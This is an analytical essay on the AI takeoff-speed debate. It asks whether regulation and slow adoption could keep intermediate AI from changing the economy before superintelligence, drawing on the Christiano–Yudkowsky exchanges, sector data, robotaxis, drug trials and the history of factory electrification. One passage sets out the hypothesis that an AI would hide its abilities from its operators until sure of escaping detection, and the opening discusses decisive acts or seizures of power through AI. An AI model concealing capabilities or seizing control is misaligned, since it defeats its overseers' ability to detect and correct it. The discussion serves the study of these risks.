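# Could slow deployment keep AI from changing the world until superintelligence arrives?

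## What are the continuity argument and the friction reply?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, from physics and engineering to planning and persuasion. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a primer for lay readers, defines it more loosely as a mind much more intelligent than any human. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, describes the leading AI companies' stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do, which is a lower bar. Before reaching superintelligence, developers would build intermediate AI, which could transform economies or armed forces if widely used but would fall short of superintelligence. The dispute is over how long that stage would last and how much people would accomplish with the AI available during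 it.

Takeoff is the transition from AI that matters a little to AI that matters overwhelmingly. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. It is less clear what should be timed. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI's effects on growth, distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI itself improves as it nears and passes the human level, and impact takeoff is how quickly its effects on the world grow. The two would happen together if firms and armies adopted each new system at once. If adoption lagged, AI could improve quickly in the laboratory while hospitals and building sites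 changed little.

A decisive action, also called a pivotal act, is a step by one actor that settles the outcome of the AI transition. MIRI, in the index to a series of debates it hosted in 2021, uses the term in a protective sense, for actions that keep any future AGI from destroying the world. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind.) A hostile seizure of power would settle the outcome just as firmly. Anyone planning such a step has to guess what the world will look like at the time. An actor has much more room to act alone if it has the only powerful AI and little else has changed than if rivals and governments have been running slightly weaker AI for years.

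### Slightly worse AI comes first

According to the continuity argument, nobody will get that much room. Its best-known version comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their builders intend). Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued in effect that:

1. Before anyone builds superintelligence, someone will build AI that is slightly worse.
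2. The slightly worse AI will be nearly as useful, able to deliver growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
3. People will use it, widely enough and soon enough for those abilities to show.
4. Therefore superintelligence will emerge in a world that is already changing fast.

Premise 1 is based on the history of technology, in which crude versions usually come before good ones. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports it with a survey of past inventions, in which large, sudden jumps were rare. The biggest exception Christiano names is nuclear weapons.

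He supports premise 2 by appealing to money and rivalry. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect six months of enormous profits. The military version of the argument bears directly on decisive action. If the final system would give its owner an overwhelming advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a fairly large advantage, and used it to take the owner's assets before the final system existed.

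The friction reply is an objection to premise 3, which Christiano doesn't state separately in his essay. He writes that slightly worse AI "would radically transform the world", which doesn't distinguish what such an AI could do from what people will let it do. He does discuss this gap under the heading of deployment lag, where he argues that current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so AI in between will take an intermediate length of time. This claim about how lags shrink as AI improves needs its own evidence.

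### The doubling test

To make the disagreement measurable, Christiano proposed a test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (He adds a companion prediction, that an eight-year doubling will precede a two-year one.)

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's blog summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). That is growth of about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So the test is whether output will grow at nearly seven times today's rate for several years before it first doubles in a single year. "Slow" is an odd word for this, and a takeoff of a few years would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

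It is also easier to pass than it sounds. In a worked example, *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. With human output held fixed, the figures are as follows.

| Year, counted from the point where AI matches human output | AI output relative to human output, start to end of year | Growth of total output |
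|---|---|---|
| Fourth year before | 1% to 4% | 2% |
| Third year before | 4% to 11% | 7% |
| Second year before | 11% to 33% | 20% |
| Last year before | 33% to 100% | 50% |
| First year after | 100% to 300% | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four rows, and a little ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. The first one-year doubling comes in the fifth row, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though AI was still producing only a ninth as much as people two years before the crossover.

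The same table assumes that AI does everything it can do, and a short delay in deployment would overturn its result. Suppose that use lagged two years behind ability, and that superintelligence arrived at the end of the last row. AI would then be producing a third as much as people, when it could have been producing three times as much. Total output would have grown by about a third over five years, which is a remarkable boom but well short of a doubling.

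Christiano treats economic output as an indicator of other large effects, including military advantages, so growth rates matter to anyone planning or fearing a decisive action. Alexander argues that in a slow takeoff it becomes obvious that something enormous is under way, governments and companies have time to react, and the outcome depends on the usual political and economic competition among many parties. In a fast takeoff, he says, there is little warning, and whoever has the first AI to take off controls what happens next. He also quotes a commenter, Raemon, who points out that a slow takeoff is not the more comfortable case, because nobody can plan a pivotal act on the assumption that the strategic landscape will stay roughly the same until they carry it out.

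### Bureaucratic time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes the sharpest version of the friction reply. On 14 September 2021 he responded to Christiano's essay in a chat channel and then debated Christiano there. MIRI (2021) published the log that November. The friction argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) starts from vaccines. Yudkowsky says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is "bureaucratic time rather than technology time", so an AI that cut the design work to an hour would change almost nothing.

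He thinks much of the economy is like this. He says that aircraft and medical technology are expensive mainly because of regulation, and that in many places it is illegal to build houses, whether the builder is a person or a machine. Flawless machine translation would not remove the barriers to trade and migration, since most of them are not about language. He also doesn't expect alarm to loosen these restrictions much, because the US Food and Drug Administration kept working slowly even when Covid had frightened everyone.

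In a follow-up conversation a week later, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then an AI forecaster at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, discussed a car that handles 99% of road situations. Such a car is nearly worthless on existing streets. It would work well in a new city fenced off from all other vehicles, and the gains would be large, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody is building such a city.

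In the best-known illustration, which is also about cars, Yudkowsky imagines a "World-Ending Company" with technology good enough to build a true self-driving car. Regulators would take a few years to approve the car for sale, and the world would end before they did. Christiano immediately replied that many self-driving cars would very likely be on the roads well before then, so the question would be whether their owners could receive the latest improvements.

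In the friction reply, regulation holds back an AI whose owner wants to sell something, but not an AI powerful enough to act without permission. It therefore delays the intermediate systems but not the last one, and the more it delays them, the more abrupt the end looks from outside. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Yudkowsky predicts that GDP will stay on trend until shortly before the world ends, and may not change even then. His second reason, besides regulation, is that output is the sum of many things with bottlenecks between them, so a leap in one moves the total very little.

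Yudkowsky's argument can also hold if AI is a good investment. When Christiano described hundreds of billions of dollars going into automating AI research, Yudkowsky replied that he expected bureaucratic obstacles to keep this from adding much to GDP. He noted that Tesla and Bitcoin had both soared in value without much effect on housing or steel.

One can hold a version of this view without expecting a catastrophe. In *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, Dourado, an economist, says AI will fail to revolutionise sectors such as housing and energy because land-use policy and regulatory hurdles constrain them. He adds that US productivity has been more stagnant in the smartphone era than at any other time in the past century. His diagnosis resembles Yudkowsky's, but on its own it implies only disappointing growth. It becomes an argument about decisive action when combined with the claim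 that superintelligence is coming anyway.

### Objections that need no friction

Yudkowsky also has objections to the essay that don't depend on regulation. Alexander sorts Yudkowsky's objections into two he calls contingent, which concern regulation and deceptive AI, and two he calls fundamental, which concern the shape of AI progress.

One fundamental objection is that usefulness has thresholds. The main example in Yudkowsky and Christiano is the chimpanzee, which Yudkowsky says has at least 95% of a human's "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of the impact on the environment. If AI development contains a similar step, the system just before it is no substitute for the system just after, and premise 2 fails. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building things, whereas companies will try to make their AI more useful at every stage, so they won't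 miss an enormous improvement that is cheap to make. Alexander found the chimpanzee analogy striking at first but came to think it deserves little weight as evidence.

Through self-improvement, an AI that can do AI research could build a better AI, which could build a better one still. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile. If each neutron sets off an average of 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction dies away. If the average is 1.001, the reaction grows without limit, though the two piles are almost identical. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up research. Yudkowsky answers that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years.

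An AI might also conceal its abilities. If it could hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators, it would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to catch it. It would act once it was certain of hiding everything, so a small gain in ability produces a large change in behaviour. Concealment, like regulation, keeps abilities out of the economy and the statistics, which is presumably why Alexander groups the two. But concealment results from the AI's incentives, so faster licensing would not prevent it.

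Late in the conversation, Christiano tried to sum up his opponent's view: Yudkowsky does not expect a model to earn a lot of money out of nowhere, even if one could end the world out of nowhere, because of regulation, local opposition to building and general sluggishness. Yudkowsky accepted this and immediately added thresholds and self-improvement as further reasons. Alexander thinks regulation was not the crux between them, which seems right about the two men. But someone who finds the chimpanzee and the nuclear pile unconvincing, and so grants premises 1 and 2, could still reject premise 3 on the basis of friction alone. Christiano is less certain of a slow takeoff than the exchange might suggest. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

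### Christiano's first answers

Yudkowsky asked where there was room for a general AI revolution before AI could overthrow governments. Christiano answered that AI could build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, computers and the many other things that go into a data centre. He accepted that some jurisdictions might refuse to build them, but called this "kind of improbable as a prediction for the whole world". A few willing countries might be enough for premise 3 to hold.

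Yudkowsky replied that countries refuse in unison. The whole developed world rejects open borders, he said, and its regulators repeat one another's mistakes more precisely than anyone could through deliberate coordination. But migration seems a poor guide to manufacturing. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the debate a few days later and who rejects the idea that regulation stifles every big boost to GDP, noted in Shulman and Yudkowsky that factories are mobile and go where governments welcome them.

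Cotra then suggested that huge gains could come entirely from lightly regulated industries that don't face the public, such as hardware and software research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. Christiano said he didn't understand why Yudkowsky kept returning to houses and healthcare. By anyone's account, those sectors are slow to expand, and they have little effect on the rest of the economy. Christiano was interested instead in the industry that makes computing hardware and everything that goes into it, which was worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year at the time.

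This shifted Yudkowsky's view somewhat. He had never considered higher output in general very relevant, but he agreed that it would matter if the whole cycle of chip manufacturing incorporated much more effective AI without hitting another bottleneck. He described a world in which GDP rises by only about 10% because the production of computing capacity, a small share of the total, has quadrupled. That world would fall far short of the doubling test, even though the industry that matters most for building the next AI had changed.

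Christiano and Yudkowsky also found a sign that both would recognise, a year of 10% growth in world output before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this was very likely, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to get. Yudkowsky would be happy to say that events were going Christiano's way if the growth came from AI having become that widespread, and not from a rebound after a pandemic.

In the most extreme fast takeoff that Christiano found plausible, AI substitutes perfectly for human researchers, earlier systems have no physical economic impact, and the explosion happens in software before the physical world can catch up. He called this view unlikely "but at least coherent". So the friction reply describes a possible scenario, and the disagreement is about how likely it is.

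### What a defender of the reply has to show

Let *g* be the time between the first intermediate AI and superintelligence, and let *d* be the time intermediate AI takes, once it exists, to change the world enough to matter for a decisive action. The friction reply holds only if *d* is greater than *g*.

The friction reply requires frictions strong enough to slow AI deployment where it matters most. Blocked housing and slow drug approvals aren't enough if chip plants, logistics firms and armies still adopt AI, or if one large country lets them. The frictions must also last until superintelligence arrives. A two-year delay defeats the continuity argument if superintelligence follows intermediate AI within a year, but matters little if it takes ten.

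The friction reply also requires that the obstacles to deployment not slow the path to superintelligence equally. AI developers need power stations, chips and buildings too. If the same obstacles delay developers by some time *s*, the reply holds only if *d* > *g* + *s*, where *d* is the deployment delay and *g* is the original gap between weaker AI and superintelligence. With a gap of two years and a deployment delay of five, the reply succeeds if AI research isn't delayed. If the obstacles delay AI research by four years, the reply fails, because weaker AI then has six years to spread.

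Christiano made one exception. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's capabilities, and then one day became willing. Friction on AI research gives weaker AI time to spread only if that friction doesn't disappear all at once.

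## How far can law and licensing hold back capable AI?

Yudkowsky relies on law more than on any other deployment friction, meaning anything other than a lack of capability that delays or limits the use of an AI system. Legal rules affect a working system in several ways, and the differences bear on whether *d* exceeds *g*. Some rules delay everyone's use, while others cap how much use is possible, however long anyone waits.

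Requiring approval before sale delays deployment. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has seen evidence that it is safe and works, and in many places the same is true of rides in driverless taxis. The delay is worst if every new version needs its own approval, since AI developers may release several versions a year. But the rules can let regulators approve updates in advance. Under a US law passed in December 2022, makers of medical devices, including those that use AI, can submit a plan for future changes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device, and updates that stay within an approved plan need no new application.

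Occupational licences work more like a cap that doesn't expire. If only a doctor may prescribe, an AI can prescribe no more than doctors will sign. The cap can still be high, because a doctor who checks a machine's advice in a minute can see many more patients than one who works everything out alone.

Liability law makes someone pay for harm, but it doesn't set when AI can be deployed or how much. A rich company can treat the payments as a cost of business, though a small clinic may not be able to. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software, and Tesla continued to sell driver assistance.

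Outright bans are hard to enforce against software that anyone can reach from a phone. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and the service was back after about four weeks. Permits for buildings, power stations and transmission lines usually don't mention AI, but they can slow its effect on the physical world, which depends on factories and electricity. Each site has its own queue and objectors.

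### Shulman's survey

In September 2021, Carl Shulman went through the official breakdown of US output and said in Shulman and Yudkowsky that he saw room for large-scale automation in sector after sector, despite such rules. Existing law permits robotic factories, where the limit is which tasks robots can do cheaply enough. It also permits software that runs farm machinery or warehouses, and shops and restaurants may use machines to take orders and track stock. The internals of software development are "almost wholly unregulated", and sales and marketing are nearly as free of regulation.

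Shulman argued that licensed professionals can mechanically pass on an AI's advice, so that each doctor or lawyer reaches more people. He thought there was money to be made even in construction, by making whatever building work the law allows more efficient.

His dollar figures were rough. The table lists them next to the most similar sectors in the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) release for the third quarter of 2025, when annualized US GDP was $31.1 trillion.

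| Activity in Shulman's survey | His 2021 figure | Nearest official sector | Value added, annual rate | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions | Manufacturing | $2,951bn | 9.5% |
| Warehouse logistics; driving | Hundreds of billions each | Transportation and warehousing | $1,034bn | 3.3% |
| Restaurants, grocery shops, hotels | About $1 trillion | Retail trade; accommodation and food services | $2,923bn | 9.4% |
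| Software | Nearly $0.5 trillion | Information | $1,719bn | 5.5% |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | Finance and insurance | $2,493bn | 8.0% |
| Housing and construction | Hundreds of billions | Construction | $1,344bn | 4.3% |
| Healthcare, through licence-holders | None given | Health care and social assistance | $2,392bn | 7.7% |
| Legal services, through licence-holders | None given | Professional, scientific and technical services | $2,523bn | 8.1% |

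Most of the official sectors are broader than the activities Shulman discusses. "Information" includes films and telephone networks as well as software, and lawyers are only part of professional services. The finance figure, however, is probably too low. The St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Industry* (2026) series, updated in September, puts finance and insurance at $2,751 billion for the same quarter and $2,935 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

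Shulman concluded that very capable chatbots would be enough to more than double GDP if they did office work, sold things and coached manual workers. He thought this would hold even with strong Baumol effects, where sectors that don't improve take up a growing share of spending.

The survey lists things the law doesn't forbid, which is weaker than a forecast that they will happen. Some of its entries also understate the legal limits. In finance, for example, banks answer to supervisors for how they lend and whom they advise. But the survey still rebuts the claim that regulation blocks nearly everything.

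### Where the rules bind

Eli Dourado also went sector by sector in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), but reached the opposite conclusion. He looked at housing, energy, transport and health, arguing that only big sectors can change the total much.

In housing, land-use policy is the largest driver of costs in big cities, and Dourado doesn't see what AI could do about local politics. In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, pipeline, power line or mine faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, he points to a fifty-year-old ban on supersonic flight over the United States and to the Biden administration's resistance to cutting freight-train crews by even one person. In health, remote consultations came into even modest use only because of a pandemic. He cites an estimate that clinical trials once cost $10,000 per patient and now cost $500,000.

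Media is the one industry he is sure AI will disrupt, because the First Amendment keeps it open to everyone. But media is perhaps 2% of world output, and people already have more of it than they can use.

Some of these obstacles are not legal. Dourado blames most of the rise in trial costs on dysfunction within the industry, and what he calls a cartel was still keeping American estate agents' commissions at nearly 6% in 2023. Rules can also change. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the supersonic ban, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

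The two surveys contradict each other very little. Dourado's four sectors, counted generously as real estate, construction, utilities, mining, transport and health care, make up about 32% of US GDP in the Bureau of Economic Analysis table. Shulman's most open sectors (manufacturing, retail, hotels and restaurants, information, and finance) also make up about 32%. The remaining third or so is mostly business services, government and wholesale trade. So even if Dourado is right about every sector he names, sectors that make up about as much of GDP could still be open.

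It isn't obvious that blocking AI in a third of the economy would keep total output from growing quickly. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a reply to Dourado, assumes for the sake of argument that all his big sectors stagnate and looks at semiconductors alone. If that industry grew by 30% a year, it would become the main driver of faster growth by about 2040, or by about 2030 if it grew by 100% a year.

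But legal permission doesn't guarantee adoption. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, real value added rose by 8.7% in the information sector. It rose by only 1.9% in manufacturing, where Shulman found little in the law to stop robots, the same as in construction. Something besides law was holding manufacturing back, although these growth rates don't measure AI use and predate the strongest current systems.

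### The vaccine test

Yudkowsky objected that the style of reasoning in Shulman's survey fails on the recent past. Someone using it in early 2020 to forecast the pandemic would have been confident that, among the world's many regulatory regimes, some would allow factories to make mRNA vaccines well before FDA approval. A few countries willing to pay high prices, such as Israel, would buy the doses. Their experience would show that the vaccines worked, and this would break the "usual impulse towards regulatory uniformity among developed countries". Events did not go that way. Yudkowsky thought Shulman's account of the economy similarly listed reasons for optimism without saying how much to allow for things going wrong.

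Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of sectors, so they make a poor model for the rest. He also thought Yudkowsky was using the wrong baseline, because regulators did dramatically better in the pandemic than they normally do, though far worse than would have been reasonable. Shulman had bet correctly that approval and roll-out would be faster than ever, but he admitted losing an even-odds bet that the United States would control the pandemic. On the missing disasters, he said that past growth already includes a normal rate of blunders, and that AI's effect would still be enormous after a historically typical discount for them.

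Shulman has the stronger argument about how representative vaccines are. The evidence on whether countries regulated them uniformly is mixed. Russia was permissive and approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before any large trial. Hungary bought it, but the European Union's regulator never approved it. Among rich Western countries, Britain moved first, authorising the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, only nine days before the United States.

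The episode also gives a figure for *d* under the best conditions. Researchers designed the Moderna vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Eleven months is very fast for a vaccine. A delay of that length would support the friction reply only if superintelligence followed intermediate AI within a year, and only in sectors that regulators treat like medicine.

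### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are the closest thing to a direct test of Yudkowsky's argument, because he used self-driving cars as his example. In 2021 Shulman said that regulators had been keen to allow cars with humanlike accident rates, but that Waymo, Google's sister company, had apparently not reached those rates yet and was still cutting its costs.

California requires robotaxi companies to get a permit from one agency to drive on public roads and from another to carry paying passengers. Waymo got the last permission it needed for round-the-clock paid service in San Francisco in August 2023. In February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week across six US metropolitan areas. In China, where companies also need local permission, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. These are real businesses, but they are tiny compared with Uber,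 which handles tens of millions of trips a day worldwide.

Christiano was right that many self-driving cars would be on the roads before superintelligence arrives. In the cities that allow them, permitting slowed the cars and shaped where they could go, but it took less time than the years of engineering needed to build a car good enough to permit.

The law did stop robotaxis in New York State, which requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to allow limited robotaxi services outside New York City. She withdrew the proposal the next month because it lacked support in the legislature, even though Waymo's record in other states was already public.

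Regulators can also stop one company while leaving its rival alone. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Its rival Waymo kept operating in the city. Regulation holds a technology back much less when an accident stops only the firm involved.

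### Drugs, doctors and therapists

The argument that friction will hold back AI is stronger in medicine. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and says it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug, which it had by early 2021. The company announced in September 2026 that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial (the large final trial before approval) had received a dose on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well. That would be in 2029 or 2030, eight to nine years after the AI's part of the work was largely finished.

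The approval rule clearly slowed this drug, but some of the wait comes from testing whether the drug works. Researchers have to give it to people with scarred lungs and watch for months to see whether they decline more slowly. The earlier trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so a careful doctor would want more evidence even without a regulator.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects this problem to get worse. In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether regulation would destroy the benefits of AI. Amodei said he worried about drug approval, because AI will speed up discovery and "the pipeline will get jammed up". He thinks regulators built the approval process for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects, and that much of it may be unnecessary for drugs with clear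 benefits.

The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Better drugs would therefore shorten the wait for approval somewhat even under the present rules, but they would do less to shorten follow-up time, which depends on the disease.

States have taken different approaches to AI that provides care itself. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids AI to conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use it for notes and other support. The law stops companies from selling an AI therapist in Illinois, but people can still confide in a general chatbot, so it mostly shapes how AI is used. Utah, by contrast, began a trial in January 2026 in which an AI renews routine prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case.

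Patel raised a harsher proposal, a Tennessee bill introduced in December 2025 that would make it an offence to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. He feared that a patchwork of such state laws would take away the benefits of AI while doing nothing about its dangers. Amodei called the bill "dumb" but wasn't very alarmed. He said the vast majority of such bills never pass, and officials often interpret foolish laws in ways that limit the damage.

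Amodei nevertheless opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, because nobody had proposed federal rules to replace them. He would accept a national standard that overrides state laws. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in how it is regulated, although here he was defending the states' power to regulate it.

### Schools, Europe and data centres

*Education Week* reported in September 2026 that the two largest US school districts had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These rules stop use within their scope and show how quickly a large public body can impose a ban. But they have almost no bearing on the continuity argument, because students' homework isn't part of economic output and the districts have little control over what students do at home.

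The European Union has been slow to bring much of its AI Act into force. The Act's outright bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, took effect in February 2025. The much larger set of duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to as late as December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Employers could use AI to screen applicants in the meantime. Fear of future rules may have made some of them cautious, but the high-risk duties have so far influenced plans more than they have prevented any use of AI. The delay is also evidence that regulators can yield to pressure, since the Commission proposed it partly because European companies complained about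 falling behind.

Disputes over data centres suggest that the effect of local restrictions depends heavily on whether a developer can build elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against bringing a large proposed data centre within the city, which would have given it city water. The developer continued with the project outside the city limits, using a design that needs less water. In Memphis, the need for an air-quality permit barely slowed Elon Musk's company xAI. It ran gas turbines at its data centre for months without a permit, arguing that temporary units didn't need one, and the county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

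Ireland came closer to stopping new data centres. From about 2021, its grid operator turned away nearly all of those proposed around Dublin because the network couldn't supply them. A government can't quickly fix a physical shortage like this, even if it wants to.

### Does one permissive place force the others to follow?

Shulman's survey relies on the idea that if one country forbids something valuable, another will allow it, and the first will have to allow it too or fall behind. But Yudkowsky observes that rich countries tend to keep the same restrictions for decades.

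Amodei mostly agrees with Shulman about rich countries. He said that when something is clearly the best option and there is a lot of money in it, "it's actually hard for the regulatory system to stop it". He gave the example of advanced chip sales to China, which he wants the United States to block. He believes nearly everyone in Congress agrees in principle, but the sales go ahead because they involve so much money. He worries more about poor countries, where markets work badly and cures may never arrive.

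Housing fits this theory poorly. A developer who could build freely in San Francisco would make a fortune, but the rules have prevented this for decades. Existing homeowners gain from scarcity, so both sides had a financial stake. Cheap building in Houston didn't force California to change its rules, because Californians can't import apartments from Houston.

That suggests a narrower version of the argument, in which competition between jurisdictions works only on things that people can make in one place and sell in another. American farmers have planted genetically modified crops since 1996, while most of the European Union still grows none, which Yudkowsky could fairly cite as uniformity within Europe. But European farmers feed their animals imported modified soya, so Europe's economy still uses the technology. Factory goods, software and chips can also be imported, but houses, taxi rides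 and hospital care have to be provided locally, and those are the sectors where Dourado finds the rules binding.

The pressure to follow should also grow with the size of the gap. A government can ignore a neighbour that grows one percentage point faster, but it would find it much harder to ignore one growing at 20% a year, especially a military rival. No rich country has faced an advantage of that size from AI, so the claim is untested. A gap also takes time to open, and a legislature takes time to respond. The friction reply requires only that these delays together last longer than *g*.

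However, the continuity argument doesn't depend on every country adopting AI. If China or a few American states use intermediate AI in manufacturing and computing, whoever first builds superintelligence will face at least one rival that AI has already transformed, even if taxis in New York still have human drivers.

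## Why do organisations adopt slowly where nothing forbids it?

American law does little to stop factories from using AI, as Shulman observed, yet most used none in 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of plants used AI in any form, based on a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. The figure was far lower when weighted by how heavily each plant used AI. Larger plants and plants that had already moved to cloud computing were more likely to use it.

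The survey predates ChatGPT, and some managers may have judged correctly that the AI of 2021 was of little use to them. But organisations have also been slow to use technologies that plainly worked, which gives the friction reply some support.

### From invention to reorganisation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known account of this slowness in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. In adoption, a person or firm decides to use a product. In diffusion, that use spreads through society, which may require firms to change their structure and governments to change their laws.

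Progress at each stage needs a different measure. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan uses benchmarks for methods, "uplift" studies (which test how much a tool helps professionals) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for diffusion. A model can set benchmark records years before it affects GDP.

Product development is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because developers have to learn from real use and can't risk much of it at first. The program AlphaZero learned chess in just hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. That loop took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

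The more harm an error can do, the more testing an organisation needs before it can trust a system. If a system runs *n* times without a failure, an organisation can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A marketing department that tolerates one bad draft in 20 can be satisfied after 60 clean drafts. A hospital that tolerates one missed emergency in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean cases, which takes about four years at 20 cases a day. Testing may have to start again with each new version of the software.

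Hospitals could pool their cases, but a result from one setting doesn't always hold in another. Epic, a medical-records company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 kinds of software that predict individuals' behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old.

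Where errors do little harm, adoption is limited by how quickly people change. A company can release a program to everyone overnight, but users still have to change their habits and learn where it goes wrong. Firms have the further difficulty that much of what their staff know is not written down. Learning how one insurer handles unusual claims may give an AI little information about how another handles them, and privacy rules may stop the two from sharing their data. Slow adoption also slows product improvement, because developers need users to learn from.

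Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast AI methods improve. In the notation used earlier, they put *d* at several decades. They don't draw Yudkowsky's conclusion, because they reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. But someone who accepted their view of diffusion and expected superintelligence within ten years would hold all the premises of the friction reply.

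### Forty years of electric motors

Their main historical example, taken from the economic historian Paul David, is the American factory. David found that the productivity benefits of electricity did not appear in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system that electricity replaced in factories. A single steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, whatever order the work required. The shaft turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

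At first, factory owners used electric motors to turn the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing belts. Owners then moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Only "unit drive", with a separate motor on every machine, made the shafts unnecessary. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, house them in lighter, single-storey buildings, and shut down one section without stopping the others.

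The following table is based on horsepower and productivity figures from Devine's 1982 memorandum, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power for driving machinery | Growth in output per hour over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
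| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors rose from a twentieth of factory power to more than half, yet productivity growth slowed slightly. Measures of adoption in 1919 would have shown that electrification was well advanced, even though its effect was not visible in output per hour.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital together) grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for some three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

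They attribute the long delay largely to old factories that still worked. An owner with a serviceable mill would have had to scrap it to get the full benefit of small motors, and scrapping it rarely paid. In the meantime, old and new equipment stood side by side, and the old equipment limited what the new could do.

But reorganisation was only part of the explanation. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms only from about 1914 to 1917, after power companies had largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could build regional networks. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade before. David and Wright see the surge as the result of cheaper electricity and higher wages combined.

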